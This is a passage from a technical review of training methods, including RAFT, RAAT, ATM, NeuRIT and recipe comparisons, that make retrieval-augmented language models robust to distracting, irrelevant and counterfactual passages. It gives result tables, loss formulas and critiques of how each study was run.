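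| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 54.9 | 4.2 | 44.3 | 19.4 |
| | Search results | 62.8 | 4.2 | 47.8 | 17.0 |
| | Hard | 56.8 | 8.8 | 54.0 | 26.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 60.1 | 3.3 | 47.9 | 16.4 |
| | Search results | 66.9 | 10.0 | 54.7 | 25.6 |
| | Hard | 61.1 | 16.7 | 57.6 | 39.0 |

The two columns without gold are not comparable, because ordinary search misses the gold passage mainly on difficult questions, whereas the hard prompts leave it out for half of all questions, many of them easier to answer from memory.

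Selective use is clearest in the results for prompts that combine hard distractors with a gold passage. On these prompts, Hard training raised accuracy by 6.2 points for the smaller model and 2.9 for the larger, compared with training on search results. But it lowered accuracy by about 6 points for both when the gold passage came with ordinary search results, so the models had become worse at using gold passages in the prompts a real search would produce. For the larger model, Hard training also gave slightly lower overall accuracy on ordinary search results than training on such results did, on all four question sets.

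The difficulty of the distractors may not be the only cause. Judging by the test scores, about a fifth of the prompts built from ordinary search results lacked a gold passage, compared with half of the Hard prompts. RAFT's P therefore fell from roughly 80% to 50% as the distractors became harder. More practice without gold passages could by itself improve recall and weaken reading, which is the pattern in the two ordinary-search columns. Training on hard distractors with a gold passage in four fifths of the prompts would separate the two effects.

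## RAAT: training on the hardest of several noisy versions

A hard distractor chosen before training may no longer mislead the model after a few hundred updates. Fang and colleagues' retrieval-augmented adaptive adversarial training (RAAT) therefore compares several prompts for the same question at every step and trains mainly on the one that the current model handles worst.

### One training step

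Each question comes in four versions. One contains only a gold passage, and the others add an irrelevant, a distractor or a counterfactual passage to it. The training target is always the correct answer. The goal, borrowed from adversarial training, is:

minimise over θ: E[ maxᵥ L(θ, v) ]

Here θ is the model's weights, v is one of the four versions, E is the average over training questions, and L is the standard fine-tuning loss. The inner step finds the version with the largest loss, and the outer step changes the weights to reduce that loss.

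RAAT adds two terms to this. The first penalises uneven performance across the versions, and the second comes from a side task:

L_answer = L_max + 0.1 · (L_max − L_min)²

L_total = 2 · L_answer + L_class

L_max and L_min are the largest and smallest of the four losses. L_class is the loss on the side task, in which a small extra layer on top of the model predicts which of the four versions the model was given. All four versions contribute to L_class.

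Suppose the losses on the Warsaw Pact question are 0.3 with the gold passage alone, 0.4 with the Han Solo passage added, 0.7 with the founding treaty and 1.3 with the passage that names Russia. If "Hungary" is a single token, the model gives it a probability of 74% in the easiest case and 27% in the hardest. The loss for the answer is then:

L_answer = 1.3 + 0.1 · (1.3 − 0.3)² = 1.4

With a classification loss of 0.9, the total is 2 · 1.4 + 0.9 = 3.7. The training program adjusts the weights to lower this total, then moves to the next question, where a different version may be the hardest. Distractor and counterfactual versions had the largest loss in about 65% of the 9,000 updates.

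A model can reduce the penalty by doing better on the hardest version or worse on the easiest one. In the example, the slope of L_answer is 1.2 times the slope of the largest loss minus 0.2 times the slope of the smallest, so training pushes slightly towards a worse answer when the model sees only the gold passage. A model that ignored every passage would have four equal losses and no penalty. Only the L_max term discourages this, because such a model has a high loss on any question it cannot answer from memory.

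### Results on RAG-Bench

Fang and colleagues built a benchmark, RAG-Bench, from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and WebQ. A retriever fetched ten Wikipedia passages for each question. The distractor is the most relevant passage that lacks the answer, and the irrelevant passage was retrieved for another question. The counterfactual passage is a gold passage with the answer replaced by a false one written by ChatGPT. They used 4,500 questions for training and 3,000 for testing, drawn equally from the three datasets.

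The table shows F1 for LLaMA-2 7B after different kinds of training. Every test prompt contains a gold passage, and the column headings show what else is in the prompt.

| Training | Nothing else | Irrelevant | Distractor | Counterfactual | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.56 | 56.14 | 53.10 | 51.81 | 56.68 |
| Gold passage only | 80.31 | 79.33 | 73.26 | 73.08 | 76.50 |
| RetRobust mixture | 80.10 | 79.25 | 74.81 | 75.46 | 77.41 |
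| Top two search results | 80.04 | 81.09 | 75.99 | 73.10 | 77.55 |
| All four versions | 85.47 | 85.27 | 83.07 | 83.25 | 84.27 |
| RAAT | 87.15 | 86.80 | 85.14 | 86.29 | 86.35 |

RAAT scored highest in every condition and beat the RetRobust mixture by 8.94 points on average. But 6.86 of those points came from ordinary training on all four versions of each question, without selecting the hardest version or using either added term.

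The models in that comparison received different amounts of training. By the paper's description, the RetRobust model was trained on 4,500 examples, with one kind of passage per question, while the model trained on all four versions received 18,000 examples from the same questions. Fang and colleagues report no adjustment for this, although they could have drawn more questions from their filtered training sets, which held about 94,000. The RetRobust mixture also contains no counterfactual passages, so that model was tested on a kind of noise missing from its training mixture.

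The extra training seems to have mattered more than the noise, because most of the improvement at each stage also appeared when the prompt contained only the gold passage. On these prompts, training on all four versions beat the RetRobust mixture by 5.37 points, and RAAT added another 1.68 points, compared with 2.08 on average.

Another measure of robustness is the gap between a model's score with the gold passage alone and its worst score. The gap is 13.75 points for the untrained model, 7.23 after gold-only training, 5.29 with the RetRobust mixture, 2.40 with all four versions and 2.01 with RAAT. Training on varied noise made the models less sensitive to noise, but choosing the hardest version added little.

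RAAT used the same prompts as training on all four versions, so its lead over that method does not come from more data. It also based each update mainly on one version instead of giving all four equal weight. But *Revisiting Robust RAG* (Ding, Tao and colleagues, 2025) found that plain training on the top search result beat RAAT, by a wider margin on a newer model.

### What the two added terms contribute

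RAAT's average F1 fell by 0.49 points without the classification task and by 0.72 without the penalty for uneven losses. These are small differences on 3,000 questions, and Fang and colleagues report only one score per setting, so chance could account for part of them.

Removing the penalty lowered F1 by 2.88 points on prompts with an irrelevant passage but raised it by 0.73 points on those with a counterfactual one. A model that always trains on the prompt with the largest loss will seldom train on easy prompts, and the penalty may keep it from specialising too much in hard ones.

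If the two effects add up, they account for 1.21 points of RAAT's 2.08-point gain over training on all four versions, and choosing the hardest version accounts for the remaining 0.9 or so. The ablation does not include a run with both terms removed, which would be needed to test this.

### A gold passage in every prompt

Every prompt contains a gold passage, in both training and testing, so RAAT's results show that a model can learn to choose between passages, but not whether it falls back on memory when all of them are bad. Keeping only questions with at least two gold passages removed 49% of the Natural Questions test set, 38% of TriviaQA and 48% of WebQ. Search had worked badly on many of the discarded questions, and those are the cases where a user would most need a model that can ignore its passages.

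Fang and colleagues also do not report the trained model's closed-book score, so it is unclear how much of its accuracy comes from memory.

### How could a model spot the altered passage?

A counterfactual passage contradicts the gold one, so a model cannot tell which is right just by reading them. Hong, Kim and colleagues found in *Why So Gullible?* that language models were highly brittle when retrieved documents conflicted in this way, whether fine-tuned or only given examples in the prompt.

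After RAAT training, the model's exact match fell only slightly, from 83.07% with the gold passage alone to 82.10% with a counterfactual passage added. Counterfactual passages were the most harmful type of noise before RAAT training, but afterward they did less harm than distractors.

Memory can explain some of this. If the model could tell from memory which passage was right for 60% of the questions and picked at random between the two for the rest, it would choose correctly 80% of the time and score about 66%. To score 82%, it would have to identify the right answer from memory for nearly every question, or use something other than memory. Choosing between two answers is easier than recalling one unaided, so memory may have helped more often than closed-book scores suggest. Still, a 7-billion-parameter model probably hasn't memorized enough to identify the right answer nearly every time.

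Traces of the editing are the other likely source. In the paper's illustration, the genuine passage about the film *Titanic* adds $659.4 million from North America to $1.528 billion from other countries and gets $2.187 billion. The altered passage adds $659.4 million to $2.528 billion and gets $5.187 billion, which is $2 billion too much. A model could learn to spot altered passages without checking the sum, since ChatGPT's invented answers may also share patterns that it could pick up from 4,500 training questions. The order of the passages could be another clue. Fang and colleagues do not describe it, and if the gold passage always came first, the model could learn to prefer that position.

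In their code's notes, Fang and colleagues respond to the concern that an altered passage might be too similar to the gold one. They point out that every question has at least two gold passages, so the altered text can come from a different passage than the intact one in the prompt. This prevents the model from comparing near-identical texts word by word, but it does not remove traces of editing within the altered passage. A useful control would be to edit the gold passage too, replacing the answer with another correct name for the same thing, so that signs of editing no longer reveal which passage is false.

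### ATM: an attacker that trains alongside the model

RAAT can choose only among passages that the researchers prepared in advance. *ATM* (Zhu, Yan and colleagues, 2024) adds a second language model, the attacker, which learns to write more misleading ones. The attacker, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, receives the question and a retrieved passage and writes a false passage that resembles the retrieved one. The system adds several of these false passages to the search results and shuffles the list.

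To score a fabricated passage, the researchers show it alone to the answering model and compute the perplexity of the correct answer:

PPL = exp[ −(1/|a|) · Σₜ log P(aₜ | question, fabricated passage, a₁ … aₜ₋₁) ]

Here a is the correct answer and |a| is its length in tokens. A high value means the model assigned the correct answer a low probability when given the passage. For each question, the attacker then learns to prefer its highest-scoring passage over its lowest-scoring one. When asked which character Natalie Portman played in *Star Wars*, the attacker wrote about a secret role as "Mara Jade-Solo" in the first round. By the third round, it had produced "Padmé Naboo", which is much closer to the correct answer, Padmé Amidala.

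The answering model, Llama-2-7B chat, trains on the attacked lists with this loss:

loss = −Σₜ log P(aₜ | q, D′) + 0.2 · Σₜ KL[ P(· | q, D) ‖ P(· | q, D′) ]

D is the original list of passages for question q, and D′ is the attacked one. The KL divergence measures how much the model's next-token probabilities differ between the two lists, so the second term penalises any change the attack causes. After each round, each model trains again against the other's latest version. As in RAAT, the objective assumes the list contains a gold passage.

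Zhu and colleagues tested on ten passages per question. Five were the top search results, and five came from Mixtral-8x7B, a larger model than the attacker. They scored answers by exact match.

| Model | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | WebQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B chat | 23.6 | 29.6 | 8.5 |
| RetRobust (13B) | 47.3 | 58.4 | 38.1 |
| RAAT (7B) | 48.1 | 60.6 | 45.1 |
| ATM, initial tuning only | 46.3 | 57.8 | 44.9 |
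| ATM, after two rounds | 54.2 | 59.8 | 47.3 |

The results for RetRobust and RAAT are hard to compare with ATM's because those methods put only one or two passages in a prompt. The change from ATM's initial tuning is a better measure of the attacker's contribution. It was 8.0 points on Natural Questions but only about 2 on the other two sets.

Much of the gain on Natural Questions depended on the KL term. Without it, two rounds of training on attacked lists left the score at 46.9, almost where it had started. But raising the term's weight from 0.2 to 0.5 lowered the score to 44.4. Like RAAT's penalty, the KL term would be zero for a model that ignored its passages, so weighting it too heavily could weaken the model's use of them. Zhu and colleagues do not score questions with and without a gold passage separately, which would test for this.

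They did change the model that wrote the test fabrications, which helps with the question of editing traces. When Llama-3-70B wrote the passages, the gain from two rounds shrank from 8.0 points to 2.8 on Natural Questions but grew from 2.0 to 5.1 on TriviaQA. RetRobust also beat ATM by 5 points on Natural Questions. ATM may have partly learned to recognise the style of Mistral's models, since the attacker and the usual test writer both come from that family, but this would not explain the larger gain on TriviaQA.

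### Does the model represent noise internally?

In an appendix, Fang and colleagues examined whether RAAT had trained their model to distinguish types of noise. They used t-SNE to plot, in two dimensions, the model's hidden state (the vector of its internal activity) at the last token of each prompt. After gold-only or RetRobust training, the prompts did not group clearly by type of noise. After RAAT, prompts with counterfactual passages formed a separate cluster, while the other three versions stayed close together.

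Fang and colleagues take the separate cluster as indirect support for their method. This evidence is weak, partly because distances between clusters in a t-SNE plot can be misleading. The classification task had also trained the model to tell all four versions apart, so some separation was expected, but most of the expected separation is missing from the plot. The classifier's accuracy would be more informative, but the paper does not report it.

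The overlap could also be a good sign. If a model has already disregarded an irrelevant or distractor passage by the end of the prompt, its hidden state should be similar to the one it has with the gold passage alone. But the model also answers correctly with most counterfactual passages, and those prompts do not overlap with the rest. It seems to have found something distinctive about edited text, which fits the suspicion that it detects traces of the editing. The plot also does not show that the model uses this information when it answers, and removing the classification task lowered its score by only half a point.

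*How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG* (2026) compares relevant, distracting and random documents, and finds that random ones cause large shifts in the model's hidden states. These shifts are closely tied to the model declining to answer. The paper concludes that models internally detect uninformative context. However, random documents are the easiest noise to detect, and the shift may partly reflect the decision not to answer rather than the detection that led to it.

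### Training selected neurons and layers

Lee and colleagues look for the individual neurons that process relevant and irrelevant passages, then use them to decide which parts of the model to train. They call the method NeuRIT. In their main experiments, they gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct 389 questions from HotpotQA, each with a proposed answer and either a top-ranked passage or an unrelated one. The model had to say whether the answer followed from the passage. They then scored each neuron n:

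A(n) = (v₁ − v₀) · ∫₀¹ ∂P(y) / ∂v dα, evaluated at v = v₀ + α(v₁ − v₀)

Here v₀ is the neuron's activation with the question alone, v₁ is its activation with the passage added, and P(y) is the probability of the model's reply. The integral moves the activation gradually from v₀ to v₁ and adds up the effect on P(y). A neuron scores highly if the passage changes its activation and the change makes the reply more likely.

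The search found 7,380 candidate neurons for relevant passages and 7,036 for irrelevant ones, but 6,240 neurons were in both groups, so most of the neurons this method finds respond to both kinds of passage. Lee and colleagues separated out the shared neurons, then kept 100 that were specific to relevant passages, 100 that were specific to irrelevant ones and 30 of the shared ones.

The printed examples give "yes" as the correct reply for relevant passages and also for unrelated ones, such as a passage about autism paired with a question about magazines. If the experiment used these labels, the "irrelevant" neurons it found push the model towards accepting an answer the passage does not support.

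NeuRIT trains the model in two stages. In the first, the model receives five irrelevant documents and learns to end its output immediately. This stage updates only the 100 "irrelevant" neurons. In the second, the model learns to summarize the useful content in a mixed set of documents, using summaries written by GPT-4.1-mini as targets. This stage updates all three groups of neurons. It also updates the whole of the three layers where the irrelevant and shared neurons are densest, so NeuRIT trains far more than the neurons it identifies.

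Although all the training questions came from HotpotQA, average accuracy over seven datasets rose from 60.07% to 66.28%. Lee and colleagues also report accuracy separately for questions whose retrieved passages contained the answer and questions whose passages did not. RAAT's benchmark does not allow this breakdown. The PA-RAG in this table is a preference-training method, different from Bhushan and colleagues' recipe of the same name.

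| Model | Natural Questions, answer present | HotpotQA, answer present | Natural Questions, answer absent | HotpotQA, answer absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special training | 79.16 | 73.15 | 20.43 | 15.19 |
| InstructRAG | 76.87 | 74.29 | 19.54 | 11.98 |
| PA-RAG | 86.38 | 81.96 | 20.30 | 12.32 |
| NeuRIT | 86.73 | 81.75 | 25.76 | 18.45 |

NeuRIT improved on the untrained model by about 8 points when the answer was present and by 3 to 5 when it was absent. A model that had only learned to rely less on its passages would not have gained in the first two columns. This is better evidence of selective use than anything in RAG-Bench, but without closed-book scores we can't tell how much harm the useless passages still did. The last two columns count correct answers, not abstentions, so they do not show whether the first stage taught the model to abstain.

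In the ablations, the benefit came from updating the layers rather than the neurons. The full method averaged 68.46% on five datasets, compared with 62.08% for the untrained model. Updating the layers without the selected neurons in the second stage gave 68.20%, and updating the neurons without the layers gave 61.77%, slightly worse than no training. The first stage alone was also worse than no training, at 61.18%, but removing it from the full method lowered the average by 2.08 points.

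The neurons might still help in choosing which layers to train, as Lee and colleagues argue. When they chose three layers using the same number of randomly placed neurons, accuracy reached only 63.73%. But the layers their method favoured in Llama-3-8B, 29 to 31, are the last three in the network. Random layers are therefore a weak control, and training the last three layers without searching for neurons would be a better one.

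The second-stage summaries matter at least as much. When Qwen2.5-72B wrote them instead of GPT-4.1-mini and the search for neurons stayed the same, the average gain over the untrained model on another selection of five datasets fell from 4.80 points to 1.44.

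## Whether stronger models still need special training mixtures

Most of the recipes so far were developed on models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, some of which answered poorly before any training. A stronger model might already handle bad passages, or learn to handle them from simpler data. Ding and colleagues tested this by training older and newer models with eight recipes, and concluded that the benefit of complex robust training drops sharply as models become more powerful.

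### Eight recipes on four models

The questions come from HotpotQA, Natural Questions, WebQuestions (WebQ) and TriviaQA. A retriever finds the top 20 Wikipedia passages for each question, and the model receives the first five at test time. The simpler recipes pair each training question with one passage, always use the correct answer as the target, and differ only in which passage they use.

In this study, a "random" passage is picked at random from the same question's search results, so it is usually on topic and may contain the answer. An "irrelevant" passage comes from another question's results, like RetRobust's "random" passages.

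The more complex recipes are RetRobust, which mixes top-ranked, low-ranked and random passages, RAAT, which trains on the hardest of several noisy versions, and invariant risk minimisation (IRM). IRM treats each kind of retrieval result, such as gold or noisy passages, as a separate environment and trains the model to do equally well in all of them. Ding and colleagues use this form of it:

loss = Σₑ Rₑ + β · Var(R₁, …, Rₘ)

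Here Rₑ is the average loss in environment e, and β weights the penalty on the variance of these losses. If the losses in four environments are 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.3, their sum is 2.7 and their variance is 0.15, so with β = 1 the total is 2.85. RAAT concentrates on the largest loss, whereas IRM adds up all of them. As with RAAT, a model that ignored every passage would incur no variance penalty.

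The table shows exact match averaged over the four question sets. Ding and colleagues report no RAAT scores for the Qwen models.

| Training passages | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 2.21 | 34.78 | 29.98 | 32.96 |
| Gold only, questions without one dropped | 35.62 | 41.36 | 36.23 | 38.36 |
| Gold, or the top result if there is none | 39.34 | 46.01 | 38.68 | 40.75 |
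| Top result | 41.66 | 49.15 | 39.33 | 41.16 |
| Random result from the same search | 41.07 | 48.30 | 39.40 | 40.72 |
| Irrelevant | 39.82 | 45.87 | 38.27 | 39.72 |
| RetRobust | 40.74 | 47.82 | 40.04 | 41.30 |
| RAAT | 40.64 | 44.31 | – | – |
| IRM | 46.72 | 46.86 | 37.73 | 40.56 |

Training with the best recipe still improved the newer models, adding 14 points to Llama-3-8B and 8 to Qwen2.5-7B. But part of these gains came from learning to give short answers in the expected form. Untrained Llama-2-7B matched no reference answer exactly on WebQ, yet its F1 was 13.08, so some of its answers probably contained the right words inside longer sentences. Ding and colleagues interpret the model's rise from 3.30% to 30.67% on HotpotQA as greater resilience to noise, but much of it may be a change of format.

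In *The Powerless Noise*, Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026) reproduced the finding of Cuconasu and colleagues that adding random documents can raise accuracy. When they used each model's chat format, reworded the instructions and allowed answers of 100 tokens instead of 15, the benefit shrank considerably for Llama 3 and vanished for several other modern models. Truncated and malformed answers had contributed substantially to the original effect.

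### How much the gap between recipes shrinks

Ding and colleagues measure diminishing returns by the gap between the best and worst recipes. The average gap falls from 15.95% for Llama-2 to 10.92% for Llama-3, in relative percentages rather than percentage points. The Llama-3 figure leaves out the gold-only recipe, which did worst, while the Qwen figures include it. The Llama-2 average does not match the scores in the same table, which give 18.8% when calculated the same way as the Llama-3 figure.

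Recalculated in points of average exact match, the gaps are:

| Recipes compared | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 11.10 | 7.79 | 3.81 | 2.94 |
| All except gold-only | 7.38 | 4.84 | 2.31 | 1.58 |
| Also without RAAT and IRM | 2.32 | 3.28 | 1.77 | 1.58 |

The gap narrows in both model families when the comparison includes the adversarial losses. When only the choice of passage varies, the gap widens from Llama 2 to Llama 3 and barely changes between the two Qwen models.

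Most of this difference comes from IRM, which beat training on the top result by 5.1 points on Llama-2-7B but trailed it by 2.3 on Llama-3-8B. IRM's score hardly changed between the two models, while the score for top-result training rose by 7.5 points. IRM also trailed on both Qwen models, including the older one, so its large advantage appears on only one of the four models. That is weak evidence for a general trend with model strength, but it supports training on ordinary search results before trying a complex loss.

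The averages also give too much weight to WebQ, which counts for a quarter of each average but has only 278 of the more than 25,000 test questions. On WebQ, IRM led top-result training by 12 points with Llama-2-7B. Without WebQ, the gap between the best and worst recipes, again leaving out gold-only, is 5.2 points on Llama-2-7B and 4.3 on Llama-3-8B. Ding and colleagues report one score per setting and sampled answers at each model's default temperature, so chance may explain some of the smaller differences.

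Ding and colleagues' most striking example comes from models trained and tested on TriviaQA, where the gap among four of the recipes falls from 14.65% (7.4 points) for Llama-2-7B to 4.36% (2.5 points) for Llama-3-8B. When they trained the models on HotpotQA instead and tested them on TriviaQA, the gap among the same four recipes was 1.8 points for Llama-2-7B and 1.4 for Llama-3-8B. With random search results, Llama-2-7B scored 60.4% on TriviaQA after training on HotpotQA, compared with 52.7% after training on TriviaQA itself. Training on TriviaQA seems to have held back most of the recipes on the older model, and this may explain the large gap better than differences in how the recipes handle noise.

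RAAT's results are easier to interpret because the test data differed. On Llama-3-8B, RAAT scored 4.8 points below top-result training, although it had beaten every alternative on RAG-Bench. Every RAG-Bench prompt contains a gold passage, whereas Ding and colleagues test on ordinary search results, which sometimes contain no gold passage and rarely contain the edited, false passages that RAAT trains models to resist.

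### Bad passages still help in training

Comparing the two gold recipes shows that some noise still helps the newer models. One recipe drops every question for which the search found no gold passage, while the other keeps those questions and uses the top search result. Keeping them raised exact match by 4.7 points on Llama-3-8B and 2.4 on Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 3.7 and 2.5 on their predecessors. Part of the gain may come from having more training questions, since Ding and colleagues did not give both recipes the same number.

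Another experiment kept the number of passages at three. Replacing three gold passages with three random search results raised average exact match from 42.0 to 43.8 on Llama-2-7B and from 45.5 to 47.0 on Llama-3-8B. Ding and colleagues say that more random documents improve performance. But Llama-3-8B scored even higher, at 48.3, after training with a single random result, so the mixture may matter more than the amount of noise.

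Training on ordinary search results matches the conditions the model faces at test time. A top-ranked or random result sometimes contains the answer and sometimes does not, so the model gets practice with both cases. RetRobust also provides practice with both. Newer models seem not to need a carefully designed mixture, but this does not mean that they can handle noise without being trained on it.

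### Training only on irrelevant passages

In the irrelevant condition, no training passage was chosen to help with its question. A model could minimize its training loss by ignoring the passages, so if noisy training easily made models disregard context in general, the effect should appear here. Yet compared with training on top results, scores fell by only 3.3 points on Llama-3-8B, 1.8 on Llama-2-7B, 1.1 on Qwen1.5-7B and 1.4 on Qwen2.5-7B. All four models scored higher after training only on irrelevant passages than after training only on gold ones.

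Much of the loss on Llama-3-8B again comes from WebQ, where the model lost 7.9 points, compared with 1.4 to 1.9 on each of the larger sets. The difference was smaller still when the training questions came from HotpotQA, at 0.5 points on Natural Questions and 0.8 on TriviaQA.

This suggests that the models kept their ability to use passages, but the evidence is weak because the test does not distinguish between questions with a gold passage among the five results and questions without one. A model could have a similar average if it had become worse at reading gold passages and better at ignoring useless ones. RAFT had that effect on one of the technical books in the study by Bhushan and colleagues.

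Ding and colleagues also report no closed-book scores, so it is unclear how much their model could have answered from memory. With retrieval, the model trained on irrelevant passages scored 35.3% on HotpotQA and 59.0% on TriviaQA. In *Zero-RAG*, Llama 3 8B scored 32.7% and 68.8% without retrieval. The two studies used different prompts and test questions, but the comparison shows that memory alone could account for most of the trained model's scores.

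The training may also have changed the models too little to cause a collapse. Ding and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.000001, which is low for fine-tuning and changes the weights only slightly at each step. If the models mostly learned the answer format, all the recipes would give similar results, and the model trained on irrelevant passages would still use passages as it did before training. Training that model at several learning rates, then testing each version with gold passages and with none, would show whether this explanation is right.

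### Larger models and newer families

Ding and colleagues also compared models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The table shows exact-match scores on Natural Questions for four recipes, and it includes the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models from the main experiment. In the table, "gold" means the gold passage, or the top search result if the search didn't find one.

| Model | Gold | Top result | Random result | RetRobust | Best minus worst |
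|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 19.32 | 18.00 | 16.27 | 17.16 | 3.05 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 25.61 | 25.53 | 24.63 | 25.01 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.08 | 29.86 | 29.34 | 29.46 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.77 | 34.72 | 34.08 | 34.60 | 0.95 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 35.29 | 35.90 | 36.09 | 35.67 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 38.86 | 39.87 | 39.95 | 39.99 | 1.13 |
| Llama-2-7B | 36.50 | 40.20 | 38.16 | 37.71 | 3.70 |
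| Llama-2-70B | 39.23 | 40.39 | 40.39 | 41.49 | 2.26 |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.35 | 44.38 | 43.37 | 43.28 | 3.03 |
| Llama-3-70B | 44.80 | 46.05 | 43.71 | 45.84 | 2.34 |

According to Ding and colleagues, gold passages work better for models of up to 3 billion parameters, and random results work better for larger ones. The Qwen2.5 scores in the table fit this. The smallest model gained 3 points from gold passages, perhaps because it still had to learn to find an answer in a text. But the differences among the larger Qwen models are around a point, and on Llama-3-70B gold passages beat random results by 1.1 points.

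The choice of recipe does not steadily become less important as models grow. In the Qwen2.5 family, the gap between recipes falls sharply between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, then stays at about one point. In both Llama families, it is still above two points at 70 billion. RetRobust was the best of the four recipes on Llama-2-70B, so its training mixture may still help a large model.

Size is also a poor guide to performance in these tests. Mistral-7B scored 44.35% after training on top results, more than Qwen2.5-72B with any recipe. Qwen may have known less about the questions' subjects or phrased its answers differently from the references. Either way, the exact-match scores do not follow the ranking by capability that the argument depends on.

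### Confidence and attention

To explain why simple training was enough, Ding and colleagues compared the models' confidence in right and wrong answers. They define confidence as the average probability a model assigns to the tokens of its answer. On HotpotQA, untrained Llama-2-7B was 2.0 points less confident when right than when wrong, while untrained Llama-3-8B was 6.2 points more confident when right. They take this as evidence that newer models are naturally better calibrated.

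A well-calibrated model is right about 90% of the time when its confidence is 90%. Untrained Llama-3-8B was far from calibrated, with an average confidence of about 93% on HotpotQA but only 23% of its answers right by exact match. Training still made a large difference, widening the confidence gap between right and wrong answers to 12.8 points with random results and 15.2 with IRM. However, a model can be more confident in its right answers simply because it remembers them better, so this gap does not show whether it can tell good passages from bad ones.

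Their other explanation is based on a map of attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. In a single example, models trained with IRM, random results or top results all focused in layers 9 to 16 on the passage containing the answer, while the untrained model did not and answered wrongly. Simple and complex training therefore had a similar effect on this question. The example also suggests, though only weakly, that the model needed some training to attend to the right passage.

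An attention map can also miss much of a passage's influence. Kukreja and colleagues placed unrelated text before simple factual prompts. The heads (the separate attention units in each layer) that locate an answer mostly gave this text little attention, but the correct answer's score still fell. Blocking the middle-layer heads' attention from the final position to the unrelated text raised the answer's raw score by at most 0.17. Replacing these heads' outputs with those from a run without the text recovered 41% to 90% of the loss. The unrelated text had already affected the computation by other routes, so low attention from the final position to a passage does not mean that the model has ignored it.

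### Tests on later models

Ding and colleagues used models released in 2023 and 2024, and nobody appears to have repeated their full comparison on newer ones. New noise-robust training methods still appear, such as *ARMOR* (2026), and *Stable-RAG* (2026) still uses RetRobust and RAAT as baselines.

Stronger models without special training can still be badly misled. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, tested several reasoning models from 2025 on 11 datasets, adding either a random document or a hard distractor that a language model had written for the question. These are the accuracies on MuSiQue, in percent:

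| Model | No added noise | Random document | Hard distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 87.3 | 85.0 | 37.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 80.0 | 69.0 | 67.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 85.0 | 74.0 | 64.3 |

Gemini had the highest score without noise, and the random document barely affected its score, but it lost 50 points with the hard distractor, which was written to resemble the question. Smaller models have trouble even with ordinary search results. In *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, adding keyword search results lowered Llama-3.1-8B's exact match from 24.0% to 16.5% on 200 questions. Even when told to use the passages only if they helped, Qwen2.5-3B scored 7 points lower with them than without them.

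Whether fine-tuning helps newer models seems to depend on the data. Lee, Jo and colleagues built training examples with a distractor, a helpful hint, both or neither, much like the formats in *Zero-RAG*. Fine-tuning Qwen3-30B-A3B on these examples lowered its MuSiQue accuracy with hard distractors from 46.5% to 22.9%. They attribute the drop to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training erases existing skills. They did not train a control model on the same data without distractors, so the distractors may not have caused the drop.

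Training on the same data with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs instead of training the model to reproduce a target, raised the score to 50.3%. Adding a reward for quoting or paraphrasing the helpful information raised it to 51.9%. That reward directly encourages selective use of the retrieved text, because a model cannot earn it by answering from memory.

Fine-tuning worked much better in *Tackling the Inherent Difficulty of Noise Filtering in RAG* (Liu, Lin and Liu, 2026). The paper used prompts that combined gold passages with three distractors, and it trained and tested models on questions from the same datasets. Ordinary fine-tuning raised Llama-3.1-8B's average accuracy from 50.2% to 72.0%. The fine-tuned model scored 65.7% on Natural Questions and 86.1% on HotpotQA when the question came before the passages, compared with 61.2% and 82.4% for GPT-4o without fine-tuning.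 Using a larger model therefore did not make up for the lack of fine-tuning on this task, although part of the fine-tuned model's advantage must come from training on questions from the same datasets.

Liu and colleagues argue that ordinary fine-tuning is poorly suited to filtering noise. It changes the attention score between tokens i and j by xᵢᵀΔW xⱼ, where the xs are the tokens' vectors and ΔW is the learned change in the weights. To remove noise without disturbing how the model reads the relevant tokens, the change in scores has to be large and negative for irrelevant tokens and nearly equal for all relevant ones. Their method passes this change through a function that is steep around zero and then levels off, which widens the gap between the two groups without spreading out the relevant tokens' scores.

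It raised average accuracy to 74.2%, so ordinary training on noisy prompts had already provided about nine tenths of the total gain. This supports Ding and colleagues' view that elaborate methods add little to simple ones. But every prompt contained gold passages, and no control was trained on gold passages alone, so the results do not show how much the distractors contributed. Moving the question before the passages raised the untrained model's score on Natural Questions by 5.7 points, which is more than most of the differences between training recipes.

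*ChipLingo* (2026), a training method for chip-design questions, comes closest to testing whether a newer model learns to use passages selectively. Correct passages originally raised Qwen3-8B's score by 7.3 points, but after further pretraining on chip-design texts they lowered it by 5.5. After training on a range of retrieval scenarios, the model scored 59.7% without passages and 64.8% with correct ones, a gain of 5.1 points. Irrelevant passages lowered its score by 2.3 points, to 57.4%, compared with a loss of 4.6 points before this training. Special training was still useful for this model, partly because it repaired damage from earlier training, and it did not teach the model to disregard good passages.

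## When the passage is false: training to follow it or to resist it

KAFT trains a model to repeat the answer in a counterfactual passage so that it can accept corrections. RAAT instead trains a model to give the true answer even when a passage contradicts it, so that false documents do not mislead the model.

Researchers have even trained the two responses on the same data. ConFiQA, the benchmark on which Huang and colleagues tested KAFT, has single-step questions (QA), multi-hop questions with one false statement in the passage (MR) and multi-hop questions with several (MC). *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* uses the passage's false answer as the training target. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) rewards the true answer instead. Both papers report exact match for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the counterfactual passages:

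| Answer counted as correct | Model | MR | MC | QA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False answer in the passage | Before training | 41.3 | 22.5 | 49.0 |
| | Trained to follow | 87.0 | 87.7 | 91.7 |
| True answer | Before training | 22.9 | 16.3 | 24.9 |
| | Trained to resist | 55.4 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

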